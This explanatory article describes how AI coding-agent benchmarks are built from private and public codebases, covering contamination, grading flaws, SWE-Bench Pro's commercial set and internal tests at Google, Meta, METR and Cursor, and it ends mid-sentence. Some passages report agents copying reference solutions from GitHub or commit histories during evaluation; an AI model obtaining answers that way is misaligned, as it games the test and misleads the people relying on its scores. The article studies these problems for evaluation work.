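# Private and proprietary codebases as a source of realistic, uncontaminated tasks for AI evaluation

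## Why evaluators turned to code that was never published

A private codebase is source code that its owner has not published, such as a company's product or an AI developer's experimental code. Some organisations that test AI coding agents (language models that can read files, run commands and edit programs on their own) now take tasks from such code. Earlier tests relied mostly on open-source projects, whose code anyone can read on sites such as GitHub. AI developers train their models on much of that code, so a model's training data may already include a test problem, sometimes with its answer. Private code avoids this, but outsiders can seldom inspect the tasks or rerun the test.

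### How a repository-based test works

The best-known test built on whole code repositories is SWE-bench, which appeared in 2023. Its tasks are problems that developers had already reported and fixed in 12 open-source Python projects. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reproduces one from Django, a toolkit for building websites. The problem report, called an "issue", described how Django's login function queried the database even when it had received no username. The developers' fix added two lines that make the function stop early if the username or password is missing. They submitted it as a pull request, a proposed set of changes that colleagues review before merging it into the codebase.

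To turn this into a test, the evaluator gives the agent a snapshot of Django from before the fix, along with the text of the issue. The two-line change becomes the gold patch, the reference solution, which the agent does not see. The agent works inside a scaffold, the software that gives a model its tools, working environment and limits. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, a page on how the research group runs the test, describes a simple scaffold in which the model repeatedly issues a command and reads the output, with tools for running programs and editing files, until it submits its change or uses up a budget of text. Epoch blocks internet access and deletes all project history after the issue, because that history contains the human fix.

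The evaluator then runs hidden tests, which are automated checks that the agent never saw. Some fail on the old code and should pass after a correct fix. In the Django case, such a test might attempt a login without a username and count the database queries. Other tests already passed on the old code and must still pass, so a fix that breaks ordinary logins fails. The resolve rate is the share of tasks on which the agent's change passes all the hidden tests of both kinds. Scale AI's *SWE-Bench Pro (Private Dataset)* uses the same definition. The evaluator doesn't compare the agent's code with the gold patch, so a quite different fix can pass, provided the tests don't depend on details of the original one.

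### Three forms of contamination

Contamination is a model's exposure in training to the tasks, the solutions or the surrounding code that an evaluator later uses to test it. A model may have read Django's source code, and so know which file handles logins, without having seen the complaint about the database query. Or it may have read the complaint and the discussion below it, or the two-line fix. Familiarity with the surrounding code is the mildest kind of contamination, since programmers also know the codebase they work on, but a score that depends on it will not carry over to a company whose code the model has never read. A model that remembers the fix may hardly need to solve the problem.

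Liang, Garg and Zilouchian Moghaddam (2025), in *The SWE-Bench Illusion*, tried to tell these forms apart. They gave ten models only a project's name and the text of an issue, without the code, and asked which file needed changing. On SWE-bench Verified, a 500-task selection from SWE-bench, the models identified a correct file in 60 to 76% of cases. The range was 57 to 71% on other SWE-bench tasks and lower still on newer issues from the same projects, which suggests memory of particular tasks. On equally popular projects outside SWE-bench, they reported at most 53%, which suggests a special familiarity with the benchmark's 12 projects. The pattern held when they excluded issues that mentioned a file path.

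In another experiment, they showed eight models the lines just before the place where a fix belonged and asked them to continue. The models reproduced at least one changed passage word for word in 11.7 to 31.6% of the Verified tasks. Some fixes are so short that a good programmer might write the same code, so not every match may come from memory. Still, Prathifkumar, Mathews and Nagappan reported a similar imbalance in December 2025, finding that two Claude models were three times better at locating the relevant files on SWE-bench Verified than on two comparable collections of Python issues.

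### OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified

OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified in 2024. Three experts independently reviewed each of 1,699 SWE-bench tasks, and the company kept 500 that seemed clear and fairly tested. According to *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026), the set became the standard measure of progress in announcements of new models. In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting scores on it and published a two-part audit.

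Part of the reason was faulty grading. OpenAI had at least six engineers review each of the 138 tasks that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs, and they found material flaws in 59.4%. In 35.5% of the 138, the tests required details that the description did not give. For example, the hidden tests for a task from pylint, a program that checks Python code, import a function called `get_annotation`. The description does not mention that name, so a correct fix that uses a different one fails. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for behaviour that the description left out, often because one pull request had fixed several issues and the task described only one. The remaining 5.1% had other flaws.

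The 59.4% figure covers only the 138 tasks OpenAI picked because a strong model kept failing them, so it amounts to about 82 tasks, or 16% of the benchmark's 500. The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark* mistakenly applied it to the whole benchmark. Unfair tests would be more common among tasks that a strong model keeps failing. The other 362 tasks may have faults too, though more probably tests that accept wrong solutions.

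In the other part, OpenAI had GPT-5 try to get three models to reveal what they remembered about each task: GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview. GPT-5 had the task's identifier, description, gold patch and tests, and could vary its approach over 15 turns. After each turn, a judge model rated how much new, task-specific information the model had revealed. If the rating was "strong", another judge checked that GPT-5 had not given the model the answer.

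Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a developer's comment from a patch to the astronomy library Astropy. Gemini 3 Flash, given only an identifier, produced a corrected rule for validating usernames, with the right line numbers. GPT-5.2, given the identifier of the Django login task and a fragment of its description, wrote out from memory the two lines the developers had added. OpenAI calls this the exact gold patch, which is a slight overstatement. The model put the lines above the code that looks for the username under another field name, while the developers had put them below it. There, the lines would reject a login that supplies, for example, an e-mail address in that other field, so the model's patch doesn't quite work.

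The probe shows that all three models saw some of the tasks or solutions in training, but not how many, because OpenAI published no recall rate. Even a recall rate would not measure how much the scores were inflated. A model might have solved a remembered task anyway, and a questioner who has the answer and 15 turns can extract material that the model would never produce in an ordinary run.

More direct evidence that memory can raise scores comes from 31 broken tasks that GPT-5.2 solved, although OpenAI had judged them almost impossible. The tests for one of them, again from Django, require a parameter named `edit_only` that the task description does not ask for. The model's written reasoning refers to Django adding such a parameter around version 4.1. The 31 tasks make up 6.2% of the benchmark, but OpenAI does not show that memory explains all of the solutions.

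### How much contamination adds to a score

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, came closer to a measurement. They disguised the SWE-bench Verified projects by renaming files, classes and functions, reordering and rewriting some of the code, and rewording the issues, without changing the programs' behaviour. Resolve rates fell by 6.0 to 14.4 percentage points across four models. Wherever they tested the changes separately, renaming caused most of the drop and rewording the issue had little effect. This suggests that the models benefited more from familiarity with the surrounding code than from memory of the task's text.

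The experiment was repeated with GPT-5.4-mini on 110 tasks newer than that model, to check whether the disguise simply made tasks harder. The resolve rate was 17.27% with and without the disguise. This control is useful but limited, since it covers a single model and about 19 solved tasks. The 14.4-point drop, moreover, comes from a model tested only on the 300 tasks with the strongest signs of leakage.

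Elsewhere the effect is smaller or absent. In *Agentic Harness for Real-World Compilers* (2026), two models did at least as well on compiler bugs fixed after their release as on older ones, although expert reviewers rejected every passing patch one of the two scaffolds produced for the newer bugs. *FIRE-Bench* (2026), which has agents rediscover published research findings, reports no consistent advantage for findings from before the knowledge cutoff (the date after which a model's training data holds little or nothing) once difficulty is held constant. *Outrunning LLM Cutoffs* (2026), by contrast, found that agents' patches for Linux kernel crashes resembled the developers' own more closely when the bugs were fixed before the cutoff. Inflation probably depends on how widely a benchmark and its projects have circulated, and SWE-bench Verified is close to the worst case, so no single correction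 factor would fix the scores of every public test.

### Ways to avoid contaminated tasks

Evaluators can keep using public code but rewrite the task descriptions or choose projects whose licences discourage commercial use in training. The public set of SWE-Bench Pro, OpenAI's first recommended replacement for SWE-bench Verified, does both. But the original fixes remain online, and adapting tasks carefully is laborious. Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) revised that set in *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, repairing or dropping 480 of its 731 tasks, and 23 engineers spent 404 hours on the work. Before the team cut off network access, one leading model had copied reference solutions from GitHub on 351 of the tasks it solved. With GitHub blocked, it solved only 237 of those tasks.

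Another option is to use only tasks newer than a model's knowledge cutoff. *SWE-rebench* (Badertdinov, Golubev et al., 2025) automates the collection of such tasks. Starting from about 450,000 pull requests, its pipeline filters out those without tests, has a language model work out how to install each project, and keeps a task only if at least one test fails before the human fix and every such test passes after it. This produced 21,336 tasks, of which 294 were selected for a benchmark that marks every result where an issue predates the model's release. One version of the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 resolved 39.7% of SWE-bench Verified but 21.3% of the tasks from March and April 2025; for Qwen2.5-72B the figures were 11.3% and 9.3%. The task sets also differ in difficulty and quality, which makes these scores hard to compare. Badertdinov and colleagues acknowledge that automatic checks let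 poor tasks through, and their model for judging whether a task's tests are correct agreed with human labels only 67% of the time. New tasks can also end up in the training data of later models, and even a new Django issue concerns a codebase that models have likely already seen.

The remaining public route is to write tasks by hand. DeepSWE, which the training-data company Datacurve released in 2026, has 113 handwritten tasks in five programming languages. Datacurve's documentation for the benchmark, *DeepSWE*, describes tasks on active open-source repositories. Epoch AI counts 91 of these repositories and adds that nobody had merged the solutions into the projects, so the tasks and solutions were new but the surrounding code was public. *Agentic Tests Beyond the Bug Hunt*, a news report on new benchmarks, states instead that DeepSWE draws on private code bases, but its example is a task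 on a public GitHub repository.

Datacurve's new tasks take expert time to produce. In a talk recorded in AI Engineer's *DeepSWE* (2026), James Shi of Datacurve explained that the company commissions tasks through competitions and bounties, often from people who maintain the project in question. The reference solutions average 668 lines, and the tests check what the program does rather than what its internal functions are called, so an agent would avoid the pylint trap. Shi conceded that debugging and refactoring, both large parts of real engineering, are underrepresented. Anyone can download the tasks, tests and solutions, so models trained after the release may have seen them.

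| Source of tasks | Realism | Exposure | Cost | Openness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adapted public tasks | Changes that a project needed | Code and fix are public; wording may be new | Experts revise existing tasks | Anyone can rerun them |
| Public tasks newer than the cutoff | Changes that a project needed | Code is public; task and fix are new for a time | Low per task once collection is automatic | Anyone can rerun them |
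| Private codebase | Changes that a company or laboratory needed | Code, task and fix all unseen while they stay private | Access to the code, plus experts to prepare tasks | Outsiders usually see only scores |
| Hand-written tasks | Invented work, at best by people who know the project | Code is public; task and fix are new until release | Experts write task, solution and tests | The author decides; DeepSWE is open |

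Tasks from private code share features with both adapted and hand-written tasks. Somebody once needed the change and made it, as with an adapted task, so the evaluator starts with a real problem, a working solution and perhaps some tests. But the solution has never been public, which is also true of a hand-written task. The cost should therefore fall between the two, though it depends on what the owner charges for access. Of the three kinds of task, only those from private code also keep the surrounding code hidden, and they are the hardest for anyone else to check. Ganhotra makes this last criticism of the internal benchmarks that OpenAI, Anthropic and the coding-tool company Cursor cite when they launch models.

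Keeping a codebase private does not fix bad grading. In July 2026 OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of SWE-Bench Pro after estimating that about 30% of the public tasks were so flawed that passing or failing them was weak evidence of an agent's ability. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* traces the flaws to the source material, because developers write the tests in a pull request to check one particular change, not to judge every possible solution. Developers inside a company write tests for the same purpose.

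Evaluators get private code from three kinds of owner. Some license it from businesses. *SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng, Da and colleagues, 2025) describes a commercial set that Scale AI built from 18 repositories licensed from young startups. Software companies can use the code they already own, which many keep in a monorepo, one large repository for most of the organisation's work. AI developers, including OpenAI, also build tests from their own research code, and these tasks resemble the work of the people who train the models.

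## Buying commercial repositories and turning them into tasks

Scale AI, which supplies data and tests to AI developers, released SWE-Bench Pro in September 2025. Of its 1,865 tasks, 276 come from private code, most of it written at startups. Deng and colleagues, who built the benchmark, believe no researchers had systematically made tasks from private code before, though they say companies may have done so internally. The other tasks come from open-source projects, and Scale has released fewer than half of those.

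| Set | Tasks | Repositories | Code | What outsiders get |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public | 731 | 11 | Open source | Tasks, code and scores |
| Held-out | 858 | 12 | Open source | Neither tasks nor scores |
| Commercial | 276 | 18 | Proprietary | Scores only |

The open-source projects all have copyleft licences such as the GPL, which require anyone who distributes software built on the code to share it on the same terms. Scale expects this to deter AI developers from training on the code, but nothing stops them technically. Scale is keeping the held-out tasks unreleased so that it can check for overfitting later. If a model did much better on the public tasks than on similar held-out ones, its developer would probably have tuned it to the public tasks. Only the commercial set uses private code. The projects behind the held-out tasks are online, along with the developers' fixes, and Scale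 keeps secret only which fixes it chose and how it described them.

Scale's accounts of where the commercial code came from don't quite match. Deng and colleagues write at one point that they contacted startups and purchased their repositories. Elsewhere they list companies Scale had acquired, startups its employees had founded, and codebases it bought through data partnerships. In the launch announcement, they refer only to "Scale's internal assets". Scale therefore seems to have bought some of the 18 repositories for their code and to have already had others.

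The arrangements let Scale publish how well each model does but not the code, which Deng and colleagues say they "cannot release for legal reasons". The task descriptions and tests also stay private. They would reveal a good deal about the code, since tests contain function names and expected results. To avoid leaking the commercial set, Deng and colleagues used only the public set to analyze why agents fail, so readers can learn how often an agent failed on the startups' code but not what it got wrong.

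### From a commit to a task

Scale AI describes the same four stages for the commercial set as for the public one: choosing repositories, building a working environment, extracting candidate tasks from each project's history, and writing task descriptions. The invented example below shows what happens to a single code change.

Suppose a startup sells subscription software written in Python. A customer pays €90 for a 30-day month and moves to a €30 plan after 10 days. With 20 days left, the customer should get a credit for two thirds of the €60 difference, or €40, but the software gives none. A developer fixes this in a commit, a saved set of edits with a short message, in this case "downgrade credits, see Tuesday thread".

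Scale uses pairs of consecutive commits to get the codebase just before and after a change. In this case the developer edited 45 lines in three program files and added four tests to a test file. The 45 lines become the gold patch, and the edits to the test file become the test patch. Scale skips changes of ten lines or fewer. Its gold patches average 107.4 lines across 4.1 files, whereas 161 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified need only one or two lines.

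Deng and colleagues keep a pair only if the change fixes a bug or adds a feature and the tests detect the change. They first add the new tests to the old code, and the test for a €40 credit fails. Then they apply the gold patch, and that test passes. Older tests, such as one that checks the charge for moving to a more expensive plan, must pass both times. If the developer had fixed the bug without writing a test, Scale would have had no test to grade solutions with and would have dropped the pair.

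An agent can do little with "see Tuesday thread", so a person now writes a fuller description. Deng and colleagues give a real example from the public set, where the whole commit message was "enable vCard v4.0 contact import (close #1328)". The annotator expanded it into a report with steps to reproduce the problem and the expected behaviour. For the billing bug, the problem statement might explain that customers who move to a cheaper plan mid-month get no credit for time they have paid for.

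The description also includes requirements and an interface to make the grading fair. The requirements list behaviour that the tests check. If a test expects the invoice line "Credit for unused time", the requirements give those exact words. The interface lists the names and locations that the tests rely on, which here might be a function called `calculate_credit` in `billing/credits.py`. This guards against mismatched names, as in the pylint task. Neither part is supposed to reveal how the solution works.

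Engineers also build a container, a packaged environment with the right version of Python, the libraries and the database that the billing tests need. Scale runs the tests three times with the gold patch in place and drops any that do not pass every time. One of the four new tests compares the time on the credit note with the current second, so it fails if the clock moves to the next second before the comparison, and Scale drops it. Reviewers then remove tests that are irrelevant to the description or too broad. They remove the test for the colour of an export button, which the developer had also changed in the same commit. If no tests had remained, Scale would have dropped the whole task.

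Two new tests remain, one for the amount and one for the wording on the invoice. The agent receives the old code and the full description, and it succeeds if its patch passes the new tests and the older ones. The task may still contain mistakes. If the annotator forgot to mention the invoice wording, an agent that credited €40 as a "Refund for unused days" would fail. An agent that also credited people with unpaid invoices would pass if the tests covered only customers who had paid.

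### What is harder with a company's code

A company's software can be harder to run elsewhere than an open-source project because outsiders never needed to install it. A billing program might ask an internal service for tax rates, or use the company's account with a payment provider. Without those connections, some tests fail whatever the agent does. Engineers can write a stand-in that returns prepared answers, but if it behaves differently from the real service, the tests may reject good patches. They can also drop the affected tests, but then the benchmark loses changes that connect one system to another, which make up much of a company's work.

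Grading software and test environments cause problems even with open code. When Dan and colleagues revised the public set for SWE-Bench Pro V2, they repaired or discarded 480 tasks, and attributed the faults in 247 of them mainly to the grading software or the environment. Most of the corrections were small, such as running only the relevant tests instead of a project's whole collection, but some faults determined whether a solution passed. In a task from Teleport, a tool for controlling access to servers, the container lacked a program that one test needed, so the test runner skipped the test and the grader counted it as a failure.

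Company code may also contain passwords, access keys and test data copied from real customers. The buyer should find these before annotators read the code or an agent sends it to a model developer's servers. The search should include older commits, which still contain keys that were later deleted. Replacing customer data can break tests that depend on a particular record.

Missing documentation is probably a bigger problem for task quality. A public project usually has a written issue and a discussion where users explain what they wanted. At a startup, the reasons for a change may exist only in a chat channel or in the memory of someone who has left. The annotator then has to infer the intended behaviour from the gold patch and its tests, which makes it easy to mistake one developer's choices for requirements. Few people could correct the mistake, because only a handful of current and former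 employees know the code well enough, and the buyer may not have access to them. By contrast, *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (Aggarwal and Hu, 2026) reports that users of the public set had identified problems with 119 of its tasks by the time a separate group set out to revise them.

Deng and colleagues argue that the commercial code reflects industrial practice, with complex build systems, layered dependencies and extensive tests. Some early-stage startups may well have these, but their code is new and written by a small team, while much industrial software is decades old and many people have worked on it. Banks and car makers are also likely to depend on languages such as Java and C++, which Deng and colleagues acknowledge are underrepresented in the benchmark. Scale also obtained code only from companies that were willing to sell it or that already had ties to Scale, which narrows the sample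 further.

The small size of the commercial set is another reason for caution. Deng and colleagues state that each repository contributes 50 to 100 tasks, which fits the public and held-out sets, but the commercial set has 276 tasks from 18 repositories, or about 15 each. This may be because young companies write few tests, which would leave few commits that Scale can grade. If so, the tasks would come from the better-tested parts of the code. Results also vary widely between projects. In the public set, every model failed more than 90% of the tasks from some repositories, while certain models solved over half the tasks from others. An average over 18 startups therefore depends heavily on which 18 they are. The commercial set is better evidence of how agents handle unfamiliar code than of how they would perform across industry.

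### OpenAI's audit of the public tasks

A July 2026 audit of SWE-Bench Pro's 731 public tasks led OpenAI to withdraw its recommendation of the benchmark. An automated filter first checked each task's instructions, its tests and models' attempts to solve it, and flagged 286 tasks as possibly broken. OpenAI then had these reviewed in two separate ways.

In one review, agents built on Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, investigated each flagged task several times. They could run the tests and explore the repository, so they could check whether nearby code made up for a detail missing from the description. A researcher then read the summaries and made the final decision. This review found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the public set. In the other review, five experienced software engineers examined each task and formed a view from the description, tests and gold patch before they saw the automated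 analysis. They judged 249 tasks broken, or 34.1%. OpenAI based its estimate of about 30% on these two results.

Both percentages are out of all 731 tasks, but nobody looked more closely at the 445 that passed the filter. Any broken tasks among those would raise the percentages. On the other hand, the reviewers saw only tasks the filter had flagged, which may have made them more inclined to find fault.

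OpenAI sorts the flaws into four kinds:

- Overly strict tests demand details of implementation that the description does not ask for, as with the invoice wording in the billing example.
- Underspecified descriptions leave out something that the tests check and that a developer could not reasonably infer. In a task from the security scanner Vuls, which Dan and colleagues describe, agents reported an application as "Sample.app", while the test expected "Sample".
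- Low-coverage tests check too little, so incomplete work passes. Dan and colleagues found a task from Flipt, a tool for switching software features on and off, whose tests covered only the error cases of a new cache. A function that always reported finding nothing would pass.
- Misleading descriptions ask for something other than what the tests require. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* gives an example from the book catalogue Open Library, where the description called for one space and the hidden test expected two.

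The engineers and the agents disagreed most about low-coverage tests. The engineers chose low coverage as the main flaw in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, and the agents chose it in 4.1%. Such tests tend to be harder to notice than overly strict ones, which fail good solutions, because nobody has a reason to recheck a solution that passes.

Some flaws make correct solutions fail and others let incorrect ones pass, so the audit does not show whether scores are too low or too high. The best model had passed 80.3% of the public tasks by then, leaving about 144 failures, so it must have passed at least 56 of the 200 tasks that the agents' review judged broken and at least 105 of the 249 that the engineers judged broken. It may have benefited from weak tests, guessed an unstated detail, or had access to the original fix. The analysis firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-Bench Pro from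 its coding index in June because, according to The Decoder, some models had copied solutions from the projects' commit histories.

An independent study by Aggarwal and Hu, of Purdue University, reached a similar figure using a different method. They gave two language models the description and tests of each of the 731 public tasks, and asked whether every sensible fix by a competent developer would pass. They counted a task as flawed only if both models predicted that some correct fixes would fail, which happened for 258 tasks, or 35%. On tasks that people had already assessed, this method caught 89% of those with overly strict tests and wrongly flagged 4% of the sound ones.

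That 35% covers only overly strict tests, so it should be lower than OpenAI's total for all four flaws. The most likely reason it isn't is that Aggarwal and Hu's models did not see the repository, so they could not tell when details missing from the description were clear from the existing code. The 4% error rate was measured on SWE-bench Verified tasks that nearly every leading agent solves, so it may be too low for SWE-Bench Pro.

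They also tested their method on failed patches for SWE-bench Verified. After a model loosened the tests on the flagged tasks, 61% of 2,186 failed patches passed. When they forced the model to loosen tests that neither judge had flagged, 29% of the failed patches for those tasks passed. Some of the 61% must therefore have passed because the tests were easier, not because the patches were correct, but the difference is large enough to show that the flags identify a real problem.

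Scale responded most fully in October 2026 with SWE-Bench Pro V2, which Dan and colleagues produced with staff from the AI developer Reflection AI. They accept that the tasks themselves cause a growing share of agents' failures. They repaired or discarded 66% of the tasks, which is far more than OpenAI's estimate but includes all the small corrections to the grading software. Flaws that roughly match OpenAI's four kinds (unstated requirements, contradictions between description and tests, and insufficient tests) account for 190 tasks, or 26%. Three groups using different methods have thus put the share of tasks with such flaws at between about a quarter and a little over a third.

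### What the hidden tests miss

Even fair tests check only what their writers thought to check. In a review published in March 2026, four active maintainers of three SWE-bench Verified projects (scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest) judged 296 changes written by AI agents, 265 of which had passed the hidden tests. The maintainers treated each change as a real pull request and did not know whether a person or an agent had written it.

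Reviewers disagree about code, so the maintainers also judged 47 of the original human patches that the projects had merged. They accepted only 68% of these. Even allowing for that strictness, they would have rejected about half of the agents' changes that had passed the tests. Some of the rejected changes had poor style or ignored the project's conventions. Others broke code elsewhere or failed to fix the reported problem. In the billing example, an agent might copy the credit formula into three different files. The tests would pass, but a colleague would reject the change because the next person to alter the formula would have to find all three copies.

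The agents had one attempt each, whereas a human developer can respond to comments and try again. The maintainers worked without the automatic checks they would normally have, and the newest model was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025. The review is therefore a poor guide to what agents can do now, but its findings about the tests do not depend on the model.

The maintainers also looked at 31 changes that had failed the tests, covering 27 tasks, and found just one task on which the tests had rejected acceptable work. Aggarwal and Hu report a much higher rate, 61%, for the same benchmark, but they deliberately picked tasks whose tests looked too strict, and the maintainers could reject a working patch for its style. The maintainers reviewed only 27 tasks from three projects, so many other tasks could still have unfair tests.

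### Why the commercial tasks probably have the same flaws

Nobody outside Scale has audited the commercial set. Its tasks went through the same stages as the public ones, and buying the code does not change why its developers wrote the tests. If the commercial tasks were broken at the rates OpenAI found in the public set, about 76 to 94 of the 276 would be affected.

The true number could be lower. Deng and colleagues state that a professional engineer reviewed every problem in the benchmark, and with 276 tasks there may have been time for more careful review. It could also be higher, because annotators had less documentation to work from and no users have reported mistakes.

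Outsiders cannot settle the question because every audit of the public set relied on material that Scale withholds for the commercial set. Aggarwal and Hu needed the descriptions and tests. OpenAI's reviewers also used the gold patches and models' attempts, and its agents worked inside the repositories. Volunteers who reported individual faults had access to all of this material.

Scale could carry out the audit itself. Dan and colleagues revised only the public set, which took 404 hours. At the same rate, the commercial set would take roughly 150 hours, which would cost little compared with acquiring 18 codebases. The agreements would have to let the engineers see the code, but Scale's annotators have presumably seen it already.

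### Repairing old tasks or writing new ones

OpenAI concluded from the audit that experienced developers should write new benchmarks specifically to test models. It argues that issues and pull requests were part of a conversation between people who could ask each other questions, so the description, code and tests never had to form a self-contained exercise. Someone who writes a task for an agent can decide from the start what counts as success and design the tests around it.

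Dan and colleagues prefer to keep the historical tasks and repair them. If the gold patch adds behaviour that a hidden test checks, they make sure the description mentions it, but they never change a test to fit a description. A second engineer, who has seen neither the original task nor the gold patch, then writes a solution from the revised description alone. They accept the repair only if that solution passes the hidden tests.

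There is some evidence that repairing task descriptions works. None of the five systems that Dan and colleagues compared had solved the Vuls task, but all five did once its description said to remove the ".app" ending. They made the same comparison for 27 repaired descriptions. Every earlier system had failed on 18 of the tasks, and all the leading systems now solve 15 of those. However, the repairs also gave the agents more information, so part of the improvement may be because the tasks became easier.

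Each requirement added to repair a task's description leaves the agent less to work out, and Deng and colleagues had already conceded that their original requirements might be too prescriptive. Loosening the tests instead risks letting wrong solutions through. Neither approach helps when the tests are too weak to begin with. Dan and colleagues chose not to write new tests for the 34 tasks with this problem, so they discarded 33 of them.

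Many old tasks may be beyond repair. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026) reports an audit of SWE-Gym, a collection of similar tasks that developers use to train agents. Language models added the missing requirements to flawed tasks, which were then checked for leaked solutions and audited again. Only 184 of 588 repair attempts succeeded. Human engineers might have repaired more, but it would be optimistic to assume that a buyer of private code could repair most of its bad tasks.

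One of the main reasons to buy a company's code is that somebody there needed the changes, and writing every task from scratch would give that up. A compromise would be to keep the startup's change as the problem and pay one of its developers to write a new description and tests. That developer would know what the Tuesday thread was about and whether customers with unpaid invoices should get a credit. The buyer would have to arrange this when it acquires the code, before its developers leave.

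## Evaluations that software companies and evaluators build from their own code

An organisation that tests agents on its own code does not need to buy a codebase, and its staff know why each change was made. Google, Meta and Cursor have published results from such tests, and so has METR, a nonprofit that measures how well AI agents handle long tasks.

Two of the studies date from early 2025. *Evaluating Agent-based Program Repair at Google* (Rondon, Wei and colleagues, 2025) uses 178 fixed bugs from Google's internal tracker. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) includes a much smaller experiment with five issues from one of METR's own repositories. The two studies tested models such as Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o, which newer models have long since overtaken, so the scores are out of date. Their findings about bug reports, tests and people still matter.

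Meta has since built two kinds of test. *REAP* (Jha, Paltenghi and colleagues, 2026) describes Harvest, a set of requests that Meta's developers typed into an AI coding assistant. In *Benchmark Factory* (Shahidi, Poon and colleagues, 2026), an AI agent assembled benchmarks for five groups of developers from changes those groups had merged. *How we compare model quality in Cursor* (Jain, 2026) describes Cursor's test, CursorBench, as based on its engineers' sessions with the company's agent.

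| Test | Source of tasks | Tasks | Grading | Scores | Released |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR's internal issues | Issues in its own repository | 5, one of them split in two | Maintainers review each solution | At least one of three models did well on two of the six parts | Text of two issues, times and scores |
| Google's bug set | Internal bug tracker | 178 | Tests, then staff review | Correct patch within 20 attempts for 43% of machine-reported and 17.9% of human-reported bugs | Results and two redacted bug reports |
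| Harvest (Meta) | Developers' requests to an assistant | 132 | Hidden tests | 42.9 to 58.2% across five models | Method and prompts for the filters |
| Benchmark Factory (Meta) | Titles and summaries of merged changes | 552 in the main comparison | A language model compares each patch with the gold patch | 65.8% for GPT-5.5, 60.5% for GPT-5.4 | Method |
| CursorBench 4.0 | Sessions with Cursor's agent | Not stated | AI agents | 16.0 to 57.8% in early November 2026 | Scores and costs |

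The scores are not comparable with one another, because the code, the graders and the number of attempts all differ.

### Requests in their original wording

Scale's annotators had to write a description for each task, but a company that records how its developers use AI can often recover the developer's original request. Harvest and CursorBench both trace merged code back to the conversation that produced it. Jha and colleagues keep a change only if it came from a single conversation with a single request, so they know exactly what the developer asked for.

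These requests are often short and leave out context. One Harvest developer reported that a search filter was broken and told the assistant to copy the behaviour of another file. Others used the internal name of a Meta system or cited an earlier change by its number, without explaining either. Anthropic's *Working at the frontier*, a customer story about Cursor, describes a CursorBench task that consists of a stack trace (the list of function calls that led to a crash) and the word "fix". Another task gives the wrong module as the source of the problem, to test whether the agent notices. Cursor therefore seems to have designed or altered some tasks for the test.

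Google's study shows how much the wording of a bug report can matter. It tested Google's agent, Passerine, on 78 bugs reported by people and 100 reported by automated tools. Half of the automated reports came from tools that detect faults such as memory errors, and half from a tool that finds tests whose results depend on the order in which they run. Such reports typically explain how to reproduce the problem. In 20 attempts at each bug, Passerine produced at least one patch that passed the tests for 73% of the machine-reported bugs, but for only 25.6% of the human-reported ones.

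The human-reported bugs also needed more complex fixes, which explains part of the difference, but the agent often failed even to find the right file. Among attempts that failed the tests, it had edited the correct file in 53.8% of attempts on machine-reported bugs and 3.5% of attempts on human-reported ones. In one run, it tried to ask the user what kind of files were missing, but no user was available to answer.

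A test built from real requests is not necessarily representative. Jha and colleagues narrowed tens of thousands of changes to 132 tasks. They dropped documentation, changes to visual design, ambiguous requests and conversations with more than one message. They also dropped every request that did not lead to a merged change, so Harvest contains only work that an AI assistant had already helped to finish. This should make the tasks easier, yet the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, solved only 58.2%. One possible reason is that the original assistant may have had access to the developer's unfinished edits, which the test does not yet restore. Jha and colleagues plan to add them.

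In *Coding-Agent Benchmarks Should Match Their Users' Task Flows*, Slinko, Golubev and Titov (2026) examined 4,782 sessions in the programming tools of their employer, JetBrains. A third of the sessions had at least three user messages, and in those sessions people switched between asking about the code, planning, reviewing and editing. Three public collections of conversations showed markedly different patterns. A set of single requests from Meta may therefore be realistic for only part of the work at Meta and unrepresentative of work elsewhere.

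### Staff who can judge a solution

Some bad patches pass hidden tests, and a company can ask people who know the code to look for them. At Google, three of the researchers checked whether patches that passed the tests did the same thing as the human fix. When they counted only those that did, the success rate fell from 73% to 43% for machine-reported bugs and from 25.6% to 17.9% for human-reported ones.

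The largest fall, from 68% to 24%, was on bugs involving test order. The check ran the tests only in the order that had originally failed, so a patch could pass by fixing that order while leaving the tests dependent on each other in some other way. An evaluator who relied on the tests alone would have reported almost three times the true success rate on these bugs.

METR had the repository's maintainers score each solution as they would a colleague's pull request, instead of using automatic tests. A solution got 1 if they could merge it as it was, 0.75 if it had only trivial flaws, 0.25 if it needed small changes first, and 0 if it needed fundamental rework. METR also tried outside contractors as judges. Scores from different maintainers correlated at 88 to 91%, compared with 50 to 60% for the contractors. Maintainers took 3.5 minutes per solution, and contractors took 8. The experiment covered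 only one repository, but it supports the idea that knowing the code makes people better judges of it.

Expert review is too slow for hundreds of tasks and many models, so Meta and Cursor use AI graders. In Benchmark Factory, GPT-5.5 scores the agent's patch out of 100 by comparing it with the gold patch, and the pass mark is between 60 and 80. Three Meta engineers checked 58 of these verdicts, on 30 tasks, and considered 40 correct, 13 arguable and 5 wrong. In all five wrong verdicts, the grader failed an agent for leaving out details that were not in the task description. OpenAI found the same kind of flaw in SWE-Bench Pro, so neither private code nor an AI grader prevents it.

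The engineers could see the grader's reasoning and which model had written each patch, and only one person rated each task, so 40 out of 58 may be generous. Jain gives no error rate for CursorBench's graders.

### A steady supply of new tasks

Companies merge new changes every day, so they can replace old tasks before models have had much chance to learn them. Meta also has a practical reason to replace tasks. Its programming tools expire after 30 to 365 days, and its code search covers mainly the current version of the monorepo, so an agent cannot work properly in an old snapshot. Jha and colleagues instead remove one change from the current code and ask the agent to make it again. As other developers edit the same files, the change can no longer be removed cleanly, and the task has to be retired.

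This constant replacement makes results hard to compare over time. Cursor introduced longer problems in CursorBench 4.0, and the same models scored far lower than on version 3.2:

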